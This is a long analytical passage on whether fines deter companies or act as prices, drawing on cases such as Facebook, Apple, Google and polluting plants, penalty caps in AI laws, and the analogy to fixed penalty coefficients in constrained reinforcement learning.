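Admati and colleagues cite an estimate that only a third of the frauds committed by large listed companies in the United States are ever discovered. At that rate, a fine has to be three times the gain for the fraud to break even on average. They also cite earlier work by their co-author Nathan Atkinson, which estimates that the largest violations of the US Clean Air Act are profitable even after the fines.

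### Facebook's $5 billion

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion. The FTC alleged that the company had broken a 2012 order by misleading users about how much control they had over their personal data. Critics pointed out that the fine was about a month's revenue. It was 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue ($55.8 billion) and 23% of its 2018 profit ($22.1 billion).

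Nobody has published a reliable figure for what Facebook gained from the violations. The company made about $56 billion in profit from 2012 to 2018, so if more than 9% of that came from the violations, Facebook gained more than it paid in the settlement. If Facebook had thought it had only a one-in-three chance of being penalised, the violations would have been worth risking for any gain over $1.7 billion, or 3% of those profits. Facebook earned nearly all its money from advertising that relied on personal data, so a share of that size is believable, but it isn't established, because Facebook could have sold most of the same advertising while being honest about its settings.

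Facebook's shares rose by 1.8% on 12 July 2019 on news that the FTC had approved the settlement. That added about $10 billion to the company's value, twice the amount of the fine. Facebook had already told investors in April to expect a bill of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the July price reflected only the news that the matter was nearly over and that the terms were no worse than investors had feared. The rise didn't prove that the fine was too small, as many people thought, because a share price can rise even when a fine far exceeds the profit from the breach, if investors had expected a larger one.

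The settlement also required the company to have a privacy committee on its board and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to certify compliance regularly. Two of the five commissioners voted against it, partly because it left Facebook's business model largely unchanged. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had failed to comply fully with the new order, and that it had misled parents about whom their children could talk to in its Messenger Kids app. The company disputed the allegations. Some of the alleged conduct took place before the settlement, so the allegations are only limited evidence about whether the $5 billion penalty changed the company's behaviour.

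### Apple's €500 million

In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits how the largest technology companies treat businesses that depend on them. Apple's terms had prevented app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store, where Apple takes a commission. The fine was about $570 million, or 0.15% of Apple's revenue in its 2024 financial year. Apple's shares rose by 2.4% that day, but the American market rose by 1.7%, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the fine.

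Apple could not have hidden the restriction, because it was in contracts that every developer could read. The gain is again unknown, but the law had applied to Apple for about thirteen and a half months, so the restriction earned Apple more than the fine if it brought in more than €37 million a month.

The Commission also gave Apple 60 days to change its terms or risk periodic payments. The law caps these payments at 5% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, or about $54 million a day for Apple. At that rate, the payments would exceed the original fine in eleven days. When the 60 days ran out in June 2025, Apple announced new terms that let developers direct customers elsewhere. It kept charging fees on many of the resulting sales and said it would appeal.

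The timing suggests that Apple was responding more to the daily charge, which would have kept adding up until the breach ended, than to the flat fine. But Apple may have been ready to obey a formal order anyway, and one case is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Companies that offend again

If fines work only as prices, companies that have paid once should often pay again. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (Polyak and Zdyrski, 2026) cites a count by the campaign group Public Citizen of 482 American federal and state settlements with drug manufacturers between 1991 and 2021, worth $62.3 billion in total. Purdue, Johnson & Johnson, GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer accounted for 48% of the money. Unlawful promotion of drugs accounted for $22.3 billion, more than any other kind of violation.

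The total does not show that these companies are unusually prone to offend, because large manufacturers sell more drugs in more places and so have more opportunities to break a rule. A few enormous settlements could also produce the 48% figure. To measure repeat offending, one would need to compare how often fined companies offend again with how often similar companies that had not paid a fine offend.

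In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said that between 10% and 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal cases that ended in a plea or settlement involved a company that had been through the process before. Most of the companies were therefore new to the federal criminal process. But only a tiny share of all companies have ever had such a case, so past offenders still seem heavily over-represented. This may be partly because prosecutors watch them more closely.

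The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 over shopping searches, €4.34 billion in 2018 over Android phones, and €2.95 billion in September 2025 over advertising technology. A court later slightly reduced the 2018 fine and annulled another from 2019. The Commission said it had increased the 2025 fine because Google had broken the competition rules before. However, it dated the advertising conduct from 2014, three years before the first of these fines, so they could not have deterred Google from starting. Google did continue the conduct after the earlier fines, though those concerned other parts of its business.

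American policy may make repeat offending cheaper. Admati and colleagues describe Justice Department rules from May 2025 that guarantee a company will escape prosecution if it reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and puts things right. In their model, such large discounts can increase total harm, because a company that knows it can settle cheaply later has more reason to offend now. The discounts may also shorten each episode of misconduct, so the net effect depends on whether the extra offending outweighs the shorter episodes.

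Studies that compare companies or plants before and after enforcement do find that violations fall, which suggests that fines have some effect on companies.

### Penalty caps in AI law

Recent laws on artificial intelligence cap the fines that companies can face. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

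The Act bases its 3% cap on turnover for the previous completed year, so the cap lags behind a fast-growing company's revenue. If revenue doubles from one year to the next, a cap of 3% of last year's turnover is only 1.5% of this year's. OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, which would cap a fine in 2026 at about $390 million. Its chief financial officer put its annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, 3% of which would be more than $600 million, but the Act does not use that figure because it scales up revenue from a recent short period to a full year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025, so its cap would be about $12 billion.

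American states have capped penalties at fixed amounts. California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models) took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. The legislature first passed it with maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but the final version cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois passed a narrower law in 2025 that bars companies from offering therapy by AI. The table compares each maximum penalty with booked revenue of $13 billion.

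| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of $13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% |
| California, frontier models | $1 million per violation | 0.008% |
| New York, frontier models | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.008%, then 0.023% |
| Illinois, AI therapy | $10,000 per violation | 0.00008% |

These percentages show how small the state penalties are, but as with Facebook, a penalty should be compared with what the company would gain from the particular breach rather than with its revenue. Publishing a safety framework might cost a developer a few hundred thousand dollars in staff time. A $1 million penalty would therefore make publishing cheaper than breaking the rule if detection were certain, as it would be when a required document is missing from a website.

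Following the framework can cost far more. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $100 million a month, and its own framework calls for another month of safety tests before release. If it skips the tests, it gains $100 million and risks a $1 million fine in California for that violation. The EU's maximum fine of $390 million would outweigh the gain if the Commission were certain to find out and impose the full amount. If the chance of that is one in five, the expected fine is $78 million, which is less than the gain. Outsiders would find it hard to discover that a company had cut its tests short, much as DuPont's neighbours had no way of knowing what was in their water.

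The number of violations may matter more than the maximum fine for each. If a court in Illinois treated an unlawful AI therapy service as a single violation, the company would owe at most $10,000, but it could owe $2 billion if the court counted each of 200,000 conversations separately. California's penalty also applies per violation, so a developer that broke its framework in many ways, or for many models, could owe much more than $1 million.

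Nobody can yet say how authorities will use these powers. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, and no fine under those rules or California's law appears to have become public by early October. New York cannot impose penalties under its law until next year.

The AI Act also lets the Commission order a company to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market. If a company with annual revenue of $13 billion made a fifth of its sales in the EU, it would lose about $217 million for each month its models were unavailable there. After two months, it would have lost more than the largest fine the Commission could impose.

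## What makes companies comply beyond the amount of the fine

American paper mills broke their water-pollution limits far less often in the year after a regulator fined one of them, and the other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills under 23 state and federal authorities from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their discharges every month, so the records show violations whether or not an inspector visited.

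The authorities rarely fined anyone. The records contain 423 violations and 24 fines, which averaged $48,000, so the expected penalty for a violation was about $2,700.

Shimshack and Ward estimated each mill's chance of a violation in a given month, allowing for its size, recent inspections, the season and the local economy. If the authority had fined any mill in the state during the previous 12 months, the chance was about 64% lower. For the fined mill itself it was 67% lower, but the difference could be due to chance. In the second year the effect shrank to about 27%, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Formal warnings without a fine had no detectable effect. Violations occurred in only a little over 1% of monthly readings, so a two-thirds cut changed fewer than one reading in a hundred.

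The mills probably learned that their regulator was more likely to fine them than they had thought. A manager who thinks a violation carries a 2% chance of a $48,000 fine has an expected penalty of $960. If the state then fines a mill upriver and she raises her estimate to 10%, her expected penalty rises to $4,800, even though the law is the same and she hasn't been fined. The Haifa fine may have had the opposite effect, by reassuring parents who had feared something worse.

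Twenty-four fines from eight authorities is not much evidence for so large an effect. An authority that starts fining mills may also have become stricter in ways the records don't show, in which case the fines caused only part of the change. Fines also follow periods of poor compliance, which tend to end on their own. That probably explains little of the effect, because these periods faded within about three months and the average fine came more than five months after the violation.

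A mill that feared a fine might also have reported false figures, though its employees could go to prison for doing so. Shimshack and Ward checked whether, after a fine, mills complied less often when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference. But inspectors had to speak to the managers before a visit, so a mill could have cleaned up temporarily. Other researchers using the same federal database found little sign that punishment deterred violations.

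### Ten or twenty times the fine

In 1991 the EPA raised its fines for mishandling hazardous waste to 10 or 20 times their earlier level. *The Effect of Punishment on Firm Compliance with Hazardous Waste Regulations* (Stafford, 2002) found that violations fell after the change, but modestly for such a large increase. The study used no data on the fines the EPA actually imposed, and other changes around 1991 could have affected the result in either direction.

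A modest response is less surprising given how much compliance costs vary. *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford, 2005) cites an EPA estimate that compliance for one later addition to the list of hazardous wastes would cost between $736 and $156,842 a year, depending on the waste and the treatment. Suppose the chance of detection is 5% and the fine rises from $2,000 to $40,000, so the expected penalty rises from $100 to $2,000. The larger fine would persuade a facility at the bottom of that cost range to comply, but not one near the top.

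Some facilities also break the rules without knowing it, because a storage tank leaks or nobody has realised that a waste counts as hazardous. A larger fine may lead managers to spend more on training, but it cannot deter a breach they don't know they are committing. Stafford (2010), in *Where Things Stand with Hazardous Waste Regulation*, a commentary for Resources, doubts that heavier penalties or more inspections do much about these violations.

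The two results are compatible. The EPA's new policy raised the size of a possible fine, but if a company thought a fine very unlikely, its expected penalty could stay small even after a tenfold increase. The fines on paper mills changed how likely other mills thought a fine was. Paper mills were also easier to influence in this way because they reported their own violations. They only had to guess whether the regulator would act, and a fine on a neighbour was strong evidence that it would.

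The evidence is mixed on whether the certainty of a fine matters more than its size. *Certainty of Punishment* notes that statistical studies tend to find a larger effect from the probability of punishment, while experiments find a larger effect from its severity. It also notes that earlier studies of regulated companies had not formally compared the two. In their study of paper mills, Shimshack and Ward estimated that a 10% larger fine cut violations by about 1%, but this doesn't settle the question, because most mills in most years had seen no fine and the estimate therefore mainly reflects the difference between some fine and none.

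There is stronger evidence for the broader finding that enforcement changes what companies do. Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the research in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* and concluded that enforcement reduces emissions as well as recorded violations.

### Heavier penalties for repeat violators

Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant's record affects how the regulator treats its next violation. An ordinary violation makes the plant a "violator", and a serious or repeated one can make it a "high priority violator". A high priority violator can leave that category only by resolving every outstanding violation, including minor ones.

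Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated what this system achieves, using data on about 108,000 plants in seven heavily polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. The table gives quarterly averages from a 2019 version of the paper.

| | In compliance | Violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine, counting quarters without one | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
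| Chance of a large investment to fix violations | not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

One Texas oil refinery became a high priority violator in 2011, after workers closed a valve that should have stayed open and a pipeline leaked benzene. The next year, the regulator charged it double the usual fine for a small release. The heavier treatment continued until the refinery made two investments in pollution control, and it returned to normal scrutiny in 2013.

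Blundell and colleagues inferred the plants' costs from their choices. In the simpler of their two models, a typical investment was as unwelcome to a plant as a $480,000 fine, and each quarter as a high priority violator was as unwelcome as a $10,900 fine, on top of any actual fines. At $610 a quarter, an ordinary violator would take nearly 200 years to pay $480,000 in fines. A high priority violator bears about $19,000 a quarter from fines and status together, so it reaches $480,000 in a little over six years. A plant that would happily pay the first charge for ever has a reason to end the second. (This ignores interest, and high priority violators pay more partly because their breaches are worse.)

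The researchers then simulated a system in which both kinds of violator faced the same fines. If the regulator collected the same total, pollution damage would rise by 164%. Keeping the damage at its actual level would require 519% more in fines. Escalation requires less in total fines because the heaviest fines fall on plants that have not made repairs, and many plants repair in time to avoid them. A uniform fine that raises the same total takes more from first-time violators and is too small to make the most reluctant plants repair.

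Nobody has run the system without escalation, so these percentages depend on the model, especially on how much it lets costs vary between plants. In the 2019 version, removing escalation raised pollution damage by 167% when costs varied, but only by about 21% when every plant had the same costs. The data also leave out small improvements in how plants operate, which fines may affect too.

Increasing the escalation by doubling fines for high-priority violators reduced the simulated damage by less than 3%. Charging violators for the full extra damage they caused, as Becker's argument would suggest, cut simulated pollution by about 13%, but average fines had to rise from about $300 to nearly $55,000 per plant each quarter. Actual fines were therefore far below the harm, and the system relied instead on the threat of harsher treatment. The English school penalties also escalate, with prosecution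 as a possible final step.

### Publicity

The EPA also kept a "watch list" of high priority violators that were slow to fix their problems. The agency intended the list for internal use, but reporters obtained it through freedom of information requests and published it, and local politicians and campaigners began to take notice of the plants on it. Embarrassment may therefore explain part of the cost of high priority status that Blundell and colleagues found.

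The evidence from workplace safety is cleaner. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began to issue press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. An employer with $41,000 in penalties had probably behaved much like one with $39,000, but the local paper was more likely to write about it. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to measure how other employers reacted. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

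The cutoff makes this comparison more convincing than a simple before-and-after study, but it cannot show whether shame or information changed employers' behaviour. Neighbouring employers also learn from a press release that inspectors are active and that penalties can reach $40,000, much as the paper mills learned from a fine. The result applies to employers who read about a nearby company in their own line of work, and a release about a distant company might have little effect.

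Johnson's evidence suggested that employers worried mainly about how their workers would react. Workers who learn that their workplace is dangerous can ask for higher pay, organise or leave. Most people who read about a polluting plant have no such dealings with its owner.

### Customers and outsiders

Economists often measure damage to a company's reputation from its share price. Suppose a company worth £1 billion loses 2% of its value, or £20 million, on the day a regulator announces a £2 million fine. If it owes no compensation, the remaining £18 million, nine times the fine, is the reputational loss.

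Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found a similar ratio for companies that broke British financial rules. The regulators normally announced nothing until they imposed the penalty, so investors learned about the misconduct and the fine at the same time, unlike Facebook's investors.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) reached a very different result in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. They studied listed companies accused of breaking American environmental laws between 1980 and 2000. The companies' market value fell by about as much as they had to pay in fines, damages and clean-up costs, so little or none of the fall could be attributed to lost reputation.

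How much a company's reputation suffers probably depends on whom it harmed. Customers cheated by a bank have a reason to move their money, and other customers may leave for fear of being cheated too. Investors who discover false accounts will charge more for their capital. But people who drink from a polluted river may never have bought anything from the factory upstream, and the factory's customers still get the product they paid for. DuPont's neighbours in West Virginia could do little damage to the company by no longer buying non-stick pans. Armour and colleagues found that companies suffered reputational losses after harming customers or investors but not after harming third parties.

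Both measurements of reputational damage include other losses. If misconduct had been earning a company £10 million and the regulator stops it, the company becomes less valuable even if every customer stays. Investors may also expect lawsuits that have not started yet. The ratio of nine therefore partly reflects lost illegal profits and future legal bills. It is also an average from a small sample, so multiplying a particular fine by nine would not give a reliable estimate of the reputational loss.

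Managers often say they fear bad publicity more than legal penalties, including over pollution. Bad publicity may hurt their careers or increase local opposition to a new permit, even when shareholders lose little. But if a company harms mainly outsiders, regulators cannot count on market losses to add much to a small fine.

### Paying without buying the tonne

A regulator can also prevent a company from keeping what it gained. The European Union's emissions trading system does this by requiring companies to make up any shortfall in allowances as well as pay a fine. Each allowance permits one tonne of carbon dioxide, and companies must hand over enough every year to cover their emissions. A company that falls short owes €100 per missing tonne, adjusted for inflation since 2013, and must still hand over the missing allowances the following year.

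A steelworks that was 10,000 allowances short when they cost €80 each could buy them for €800,000. If it didn't, it would pay a penalty of €1 million at the basic rate and still need the allowances. Its total bill would be €1.8 million if the price stayed the same.

The difference matters most when allowances are expensive. At €130 each, a company that could settle its debt by paying €100 a tonne would save €30 on every tonne it failed to cover. That is how the American fuel-economy penalty put a ceiling on the price of credits. Under the European rule, the same company would pay €100 and then €130. Ignoring interest, falling short is cheaper only if

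today's price > €100 + next year's price

so allowances would have to become more than €100 cheaper within a year. At a starting price of €80 that cannot happen.

Paying the penalty gives the company no right to emit, even though, like a price, the penalty rises with every tonne and applies whatever the company's motives were. The company has in effect borrowed 10,000 tonnes from next year's supply, and when it buys the missing allowances, other companies have 10,000 fewer to use. The company has only delayed getting the allowances it needs, and the limit on total emissions still holds over the two years.

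The European Commission regularly reports that companies responsible for more than 99% of the emissions have handed over their allowances on time. It is unclear how much of this compliance is due to the duty to hand over missing allowances, because independent verifiers also check emissions, governments publish the names of companies that fall short, and no comparable group faces only the €100 penalty. The duty also has little effect on a bankrupt company that can afford neither the penalty nor the allowances.

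The rule can also be harsh. Billerud, a Swedish paper company, had enough allowances in its account but handed them over late because of an administrative mistake. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held that Billerud still owed the full penalty, the same as if it had tried to avoid buying allowances, and that national courts could not reduce the rate to make it proportionate.

American pollution law imposes a similar duty, though less automatically. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012), companies paid $168 million in fines after EPA enforcement in the 2011 fiscal year, but the same actions required them to invest about $19 billion in pollution control, more than 100 times the fines. The $19 billion overstates the extra burden, because it includes money companies should have spent earlier and some they might have spent anyway.

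A company that must eventually make a required investment gains only from delaying it. Suppose a plant avoids buying a $10 million filter, and the regulator is certain to find out after five years. If the plant never has to install the filter, it saves $10 million. If it has to install one when it is caught, it saves only $3.2 million, because paying $10 million five years later has a present value of $6.8 million at a discount rate of 8% a year. Having to install the filter therefore reduces the fine needed to remove the gain by about two-thirds. Under the EPA's guidelines, the fine includes the company's economic benefit from the breach, which removes the remaining gain if detection is certain.

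### Taking the option away

Courts and regulators can also forbid a company to continue, whatever it offers to pay. A court can issue an injunction, which orders a company to do something or to stop doing it. A regulator may withdraw the licence that a bank or an auditor needs, and a government may refuse to buy from a company that has broken the law. The European Commission can similarly take an AI model off the market.

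Injunctions resemble a hard constraint, but a company can still disobey one. In 2021 an American judge ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27% on the resulting purchases, which left developers little reason to use them. In 2025 the judge found that Apple had wilfully violated the order. An injunction's force depends on how the court responds to disobedience, which can include daily fines, a stricter order or a referral for criminal prosecution. A company cannot settle the matter by paying a fine and carrying on, because it would still be defying the court.

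Regulators are often reluctant to use these powers against companies that many people depend on. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen stopped auditing listed companies after its conviction in 2002, and tens of thousands of employees lost their jobs or moved to competitors. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. In 2012, the bank HSBC paid $1.9 billion over failures that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money, and the US Justice Department agreed not to prosecute if the bank met certain conditions. A congressional staff report later found that senior officials had overruled prosecutors who recommended charges, because the officials feared damage to the financial system.

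Exclusion from public contracts has the same problem. In 2009 the drug company Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion over unlawful drug promotion. A conviction would have barred Pfizer from selling to the large American public health programmes, and this would also have hurt patients who needed its medicines. The government instead accepted a guilty plea from a subsidiary, which was excluded while Pfizer kept selling. If a company knows that the government will not exclude it, the threat adds almost nothing to its expected penalty.

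A regulator can restrict a company without closing it, for example by banning one product, shutting one unsafe plant or stopping the company from expanding. In 2018 the US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, after the bank had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Existing customers could still use their accounts. Wells Fargo could not pay to have the limit lifted and had to improve its management and controls first. The Federal Reserve kept the limit until June 2025.

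The Wells Fargo case shows that regulators can constrain a very large company without closing it. It is weaker evidence that the limit itself changed the bank's conduct, because the bank also replaced its leaders and paid billions of dollars in penalties and compensation over the same period. The improvement took more than seven years.

Some evidence suggests that officials exaggerate the danger of convicting companies. *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (Markoff, 2013) found no listed company that failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010. (Arthur Andersen was not included because it was a partnership.) But prosecutors may have convicted only companies they expected to survive, or arranged pleas that let companies keep their licences and public contracts. The result therefore supports prosecuting more large companies, but is weaker evidence of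 what would happen if a government took away a licence that a major bank needed.

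## Why a fixed penalty in a reward function works as a price

The Federal Reserve set a limit that Wells Fargo could not pay to exceed, while Congress charged carmakers for every tenth of a mile per gallon by which they missed the fuel-economy standard. Someone training a reinforcement-learning agent can also either limit unwanted behaviour or penalise it, and a penalty is easier to program.

After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a number of points. Its return is the total reward over an episode, such as one drive through a simulated car park. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training changes the policy to raise the average return. The designer can also count unwanted events, such as collisions, separately from the reward. The total count for an episode is called its cost.

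Write J for a policy's average return and J_C for its average cost. In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer sets a limit d and asks for the policy that will

maximise J, subject to J_C ≤ d

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current situation and action. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) gives the full definition, which allows several kinds of cost and weights immediate rewards and costs more heavily than distant ones. The examples below use one kind of cost and add up rewards and costs without weighting them by time.

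The designer can instead drop the limit and deduct a fixed number of points, the penalty coefficient λ, for each unit of cost. The problem is then to

maximise J − λJ_C

This is convenient because the program can subtract λ from the reward whenever a collision happens, and any ordinary learning algorithm can train on the result. But d no longer appears anywhere. Suppose a change of policy raises the average return by ΔJ and the average cost by ΔJ_C. It improves the penalised score if

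ΔJ ÷ ΔJ_C > λ

The penalty λ is an exchange rate between cost and return. The agent accepts one more unit of cost whenever doing so adds more than λ points of return. This is Becker's inequality, with a detection probability of 1 if the simulator records every collision. If a faulty sensor missed half of them, the average penalty per collision would be λ/2.

### Three policies and one limit

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) describes 25 as the usual limit for Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. Suppose the limit is 25 here too, and the agent can learn one of three policies, whose returns and costs are invented. The last three columns give the penalised score, J − λJ_C.

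| Policy | Return | Cost | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 10 | 55 | 50 | 45 |
| Middle | 80 | 25 | 67.5 | 55 | 42.5 |
| Reckless | 100 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 25 |

With a limit, the answer is the middle policy, because the reckless one exceeds 25 and the cautious one earns less.

With a penalty, the best policy depends on λ. Moving from cautious to middle adds 20 points of return and 15 units of cost, or 1.33 points per unit. Moving from middle to reckless adds 20 points and 25 units, or 0.8 points per unit. The middle policy therefore scores highest only if λ is between 0.8 and 1.33. If λ is lower, the reckless policy scores highest. If λ is higher, the cautious policy does, and the agent gives up 20 points of return to stay 15 units below the limit. The designer could calculate this range from the table, but in a real task nobody has the table before training.

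If every return doubles and the costs stay the same, each unit of cost brings twice as many points, so the range of λ that selects the middle policy moves to between 1.6 and 2.67. At λ = 1, the reckless policy now scores 150, against 135 for the middle one and 110 for the cautious one. Even λ = 1.5, which used to make the agent cautious, now makes it reckless. A cost limit of 25 still selects the middle policy.

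Returns can rise because the designer adds a bonus, moves the agent to a task with more reward available, or changes the units of the reward. Further training can also shift the exchange rate between reward and collisions in either direction, since an agent may learn to collect more reward per collision or to collect the same reward with fewer collisions.

### When no penalty selects the right policy

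If the middle policy's return is 72 instead of 80, it beats the cautious policy only when λ is below 0.8 and the reckless one only when λ is above 1.12. No λ satisfies both conditions, so no fixed penalty leads to the middle policy, even though it is still the best of the policies that meet the limit.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give a continuous example of the same problem in *Position*, a paper arguing against fixed penalties in deep learning. The task is to choose an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees that minimizes cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. Since cos x falls and sin x rises as the angle grows, the answer is the largest angle allowed, 30 degrees.

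With a fixed penalty c, the task is to minimise cos x + c sin x. Between 0 and 90 degrees this sum rises and then falls, so its minimum is always at one end. It equals 1 at 0 degrees and c at 90. If c is below 1, the minimum is therefore at 90 degrees, where sin x is twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0 degrees, where sin x is within the limit but cos x is as large as it can be. Setting c = 0.58 makes the slope zero at the correct angle, 30 degrees, but that point is the maximum of the sum, so this penalty makes the correct angle the worst choice.

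An agent can sometimes avoid this difficulty by mixing policies. When the middle policy returns 72, the cautious and reckless policies tie at λ = 1 with 50 points each. If the agent chooses between these two at random before each episode, picking the cautious policy 62.5% of the time and the reckless one 37.5%, its average cost is 0.625 × 10 + 0.375 × 50 = 25 and its average return is 75. The mixture meets the limit and has a higher average return than the middle policy, so it solves the constrained problem as written.

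Yet the agent is reckless in more than a third of episodes, and the cost in each of those is twice the limit. That may be fine if the cost measures battery use, which adds up over many trips. If it measures collisions with people, the designer probably wanted every episode to stay within the limit, which a limit on the average does not require. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained an agent whose average cost was 24.4, just under the limit of 25, but whose cost exceeded 25 in 36.4% of episodes.

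A limit on average cost is also weaker than a hard constraint. It rules out policies that collide too often, but the agent can still choose to collide on any given occasion.

### Why the right λ may still not be enough

A theorem about constrained Markov decision processes seems to rescue the fixed penalty. To see what it claims, give the agent a refund of λd points, so that its score becomes

J − λ(J_C − d)

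The refund is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change which one scores highest. With the refund, any policy that meets the limit scores at least as high as its own return. So for every λ, the highest score is at least the best return possible within the limit. The smallest of these highest scores, across all values of λ, may equal that best return or exceed it, and the difference is the duality gap.

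When the middle policy returns 72, the lowest ceiling is at λ = 1, where the best score is 50 + 25 = 75. If the agent has to pick one of the three policies, it can return at most 72 within the limit, which leaves a gap of 3. Mixing the policies would let it reach 75 and close the gap.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the gap is zero whenever rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. They describe each policy by how often the agent enters each situation and takes each action there. For any two policies and any weights, there is a third policy whose frequencies are the weighted average of theirs. The best achievable return, plotted against the cost limit, therefore cannot have a dent like the one that hid the middle policy. The result holds approximately for neural networks that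 can represent policies accurately enough.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable λ exists, but it may be hard to guess because the right value depends on how the environment behaves, which the agent usually has to learn. Paternain and colleagues say that there is no straightforward relation between a weight and the agent's resulting cost level, and that finding good weights can be as hard as the original learning problem.

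Even the right λ might not produce the right policy. In the example, λ = 1 gives the cautious policy, the reckless policy and every mixture of them the same penalised score. Training could stop at any of them, but only those that give the reckless policy a weight of at most 37.5% meet the limit.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen in an ordinary task. A robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much of the rest as possible in a corridor between them. From the corridor it must enter one of the rooms, and from a room it can stay or return to the corridor. Tossing a fair coin at every choice solves the task, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

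Suppose the designer instead gives 1 point for each step in the corridor and a fixed number of points for each step in a room. If both rooms are worth less than 1, the robot returns to the corridor whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the rooms. If one room is worth more than 1 and more than the other, the robot stays in it forever. If both rooms are worth exactly 1, every policy earns the same number of points, including the correct one and one that never leaves the first room.

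Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be common because constrained problems often require a random policy. An ordinary reinforcement-learning problem always has a best policy without randomness, so when a random policy is required, the right λ must leave it tied with at least one other policy.

The gap can also reappear if the designer is unsure how the environment works and wants a policy that holds up in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the gap is positive but disappears when only one model of the environment is possible.

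### Letting the penalty adjust

Rather than guess λ, the designer can have the program adjust it during training. After measuring the average cost of the current policy, the program sets

new λ = old λ + η × (J_C − d)

or zero if the result is negative. Here η is a small number, the step size, that controls how quickly λ moves. The penalty rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach as often the most practical way to train an agent under constraints.

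With the original three policies, η = 0.02 and λ starting at 0, the reckless policy scores highest and exceeds the limit by 25, so λ rises to 0.5. The reckless policy still scores highest, so λ rises to 1. The middle policy then scores highest, and because its cost equals the limit, λ stays at 1. If every return then doubles, the reckless policy scores highest again, and λ rises to 1.5 and then to 2, where the middle policy scores highest, without the designer having to know that the returns had changed.

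When the middle policy returns only 72, training repeats a cycle of eight rounds. This assumes that λ starts at 1 and that the reckless policy wins the tie there.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Policy | reckless | cautious | cautious | reckless | cautious | cautious | reckless | cautious |
| Cost | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 10 |

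The average cost is exactly 25, and the agent is reckless in three rounds out of eight, the same 37.5% as in the best mixture. But λ never converges, and anyone who stopped training in round 7 would deploy a reckless agent.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if the program keeps adjusting λ for ever, the long-run average cost meets the limit and the average return falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η. The proof assumes that some policy meets the limits with room to spare, that rewards are bounded and that measurements of cost are unbiased. The policy in any particular round may still break the limit.

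They therefore recommend adjusting λ only after training, when the agent is at work. During training the agent only learns how to act for each value of λ. Afterwards the program raises λ when the agent goes over the limit and lowers it when the agent stays under. At any moment λ is still a price, but it depends on the agent's record, so repeated violations bring a higher penalty, much like the heavier fines for repeat violators under the American Clean Air Act.

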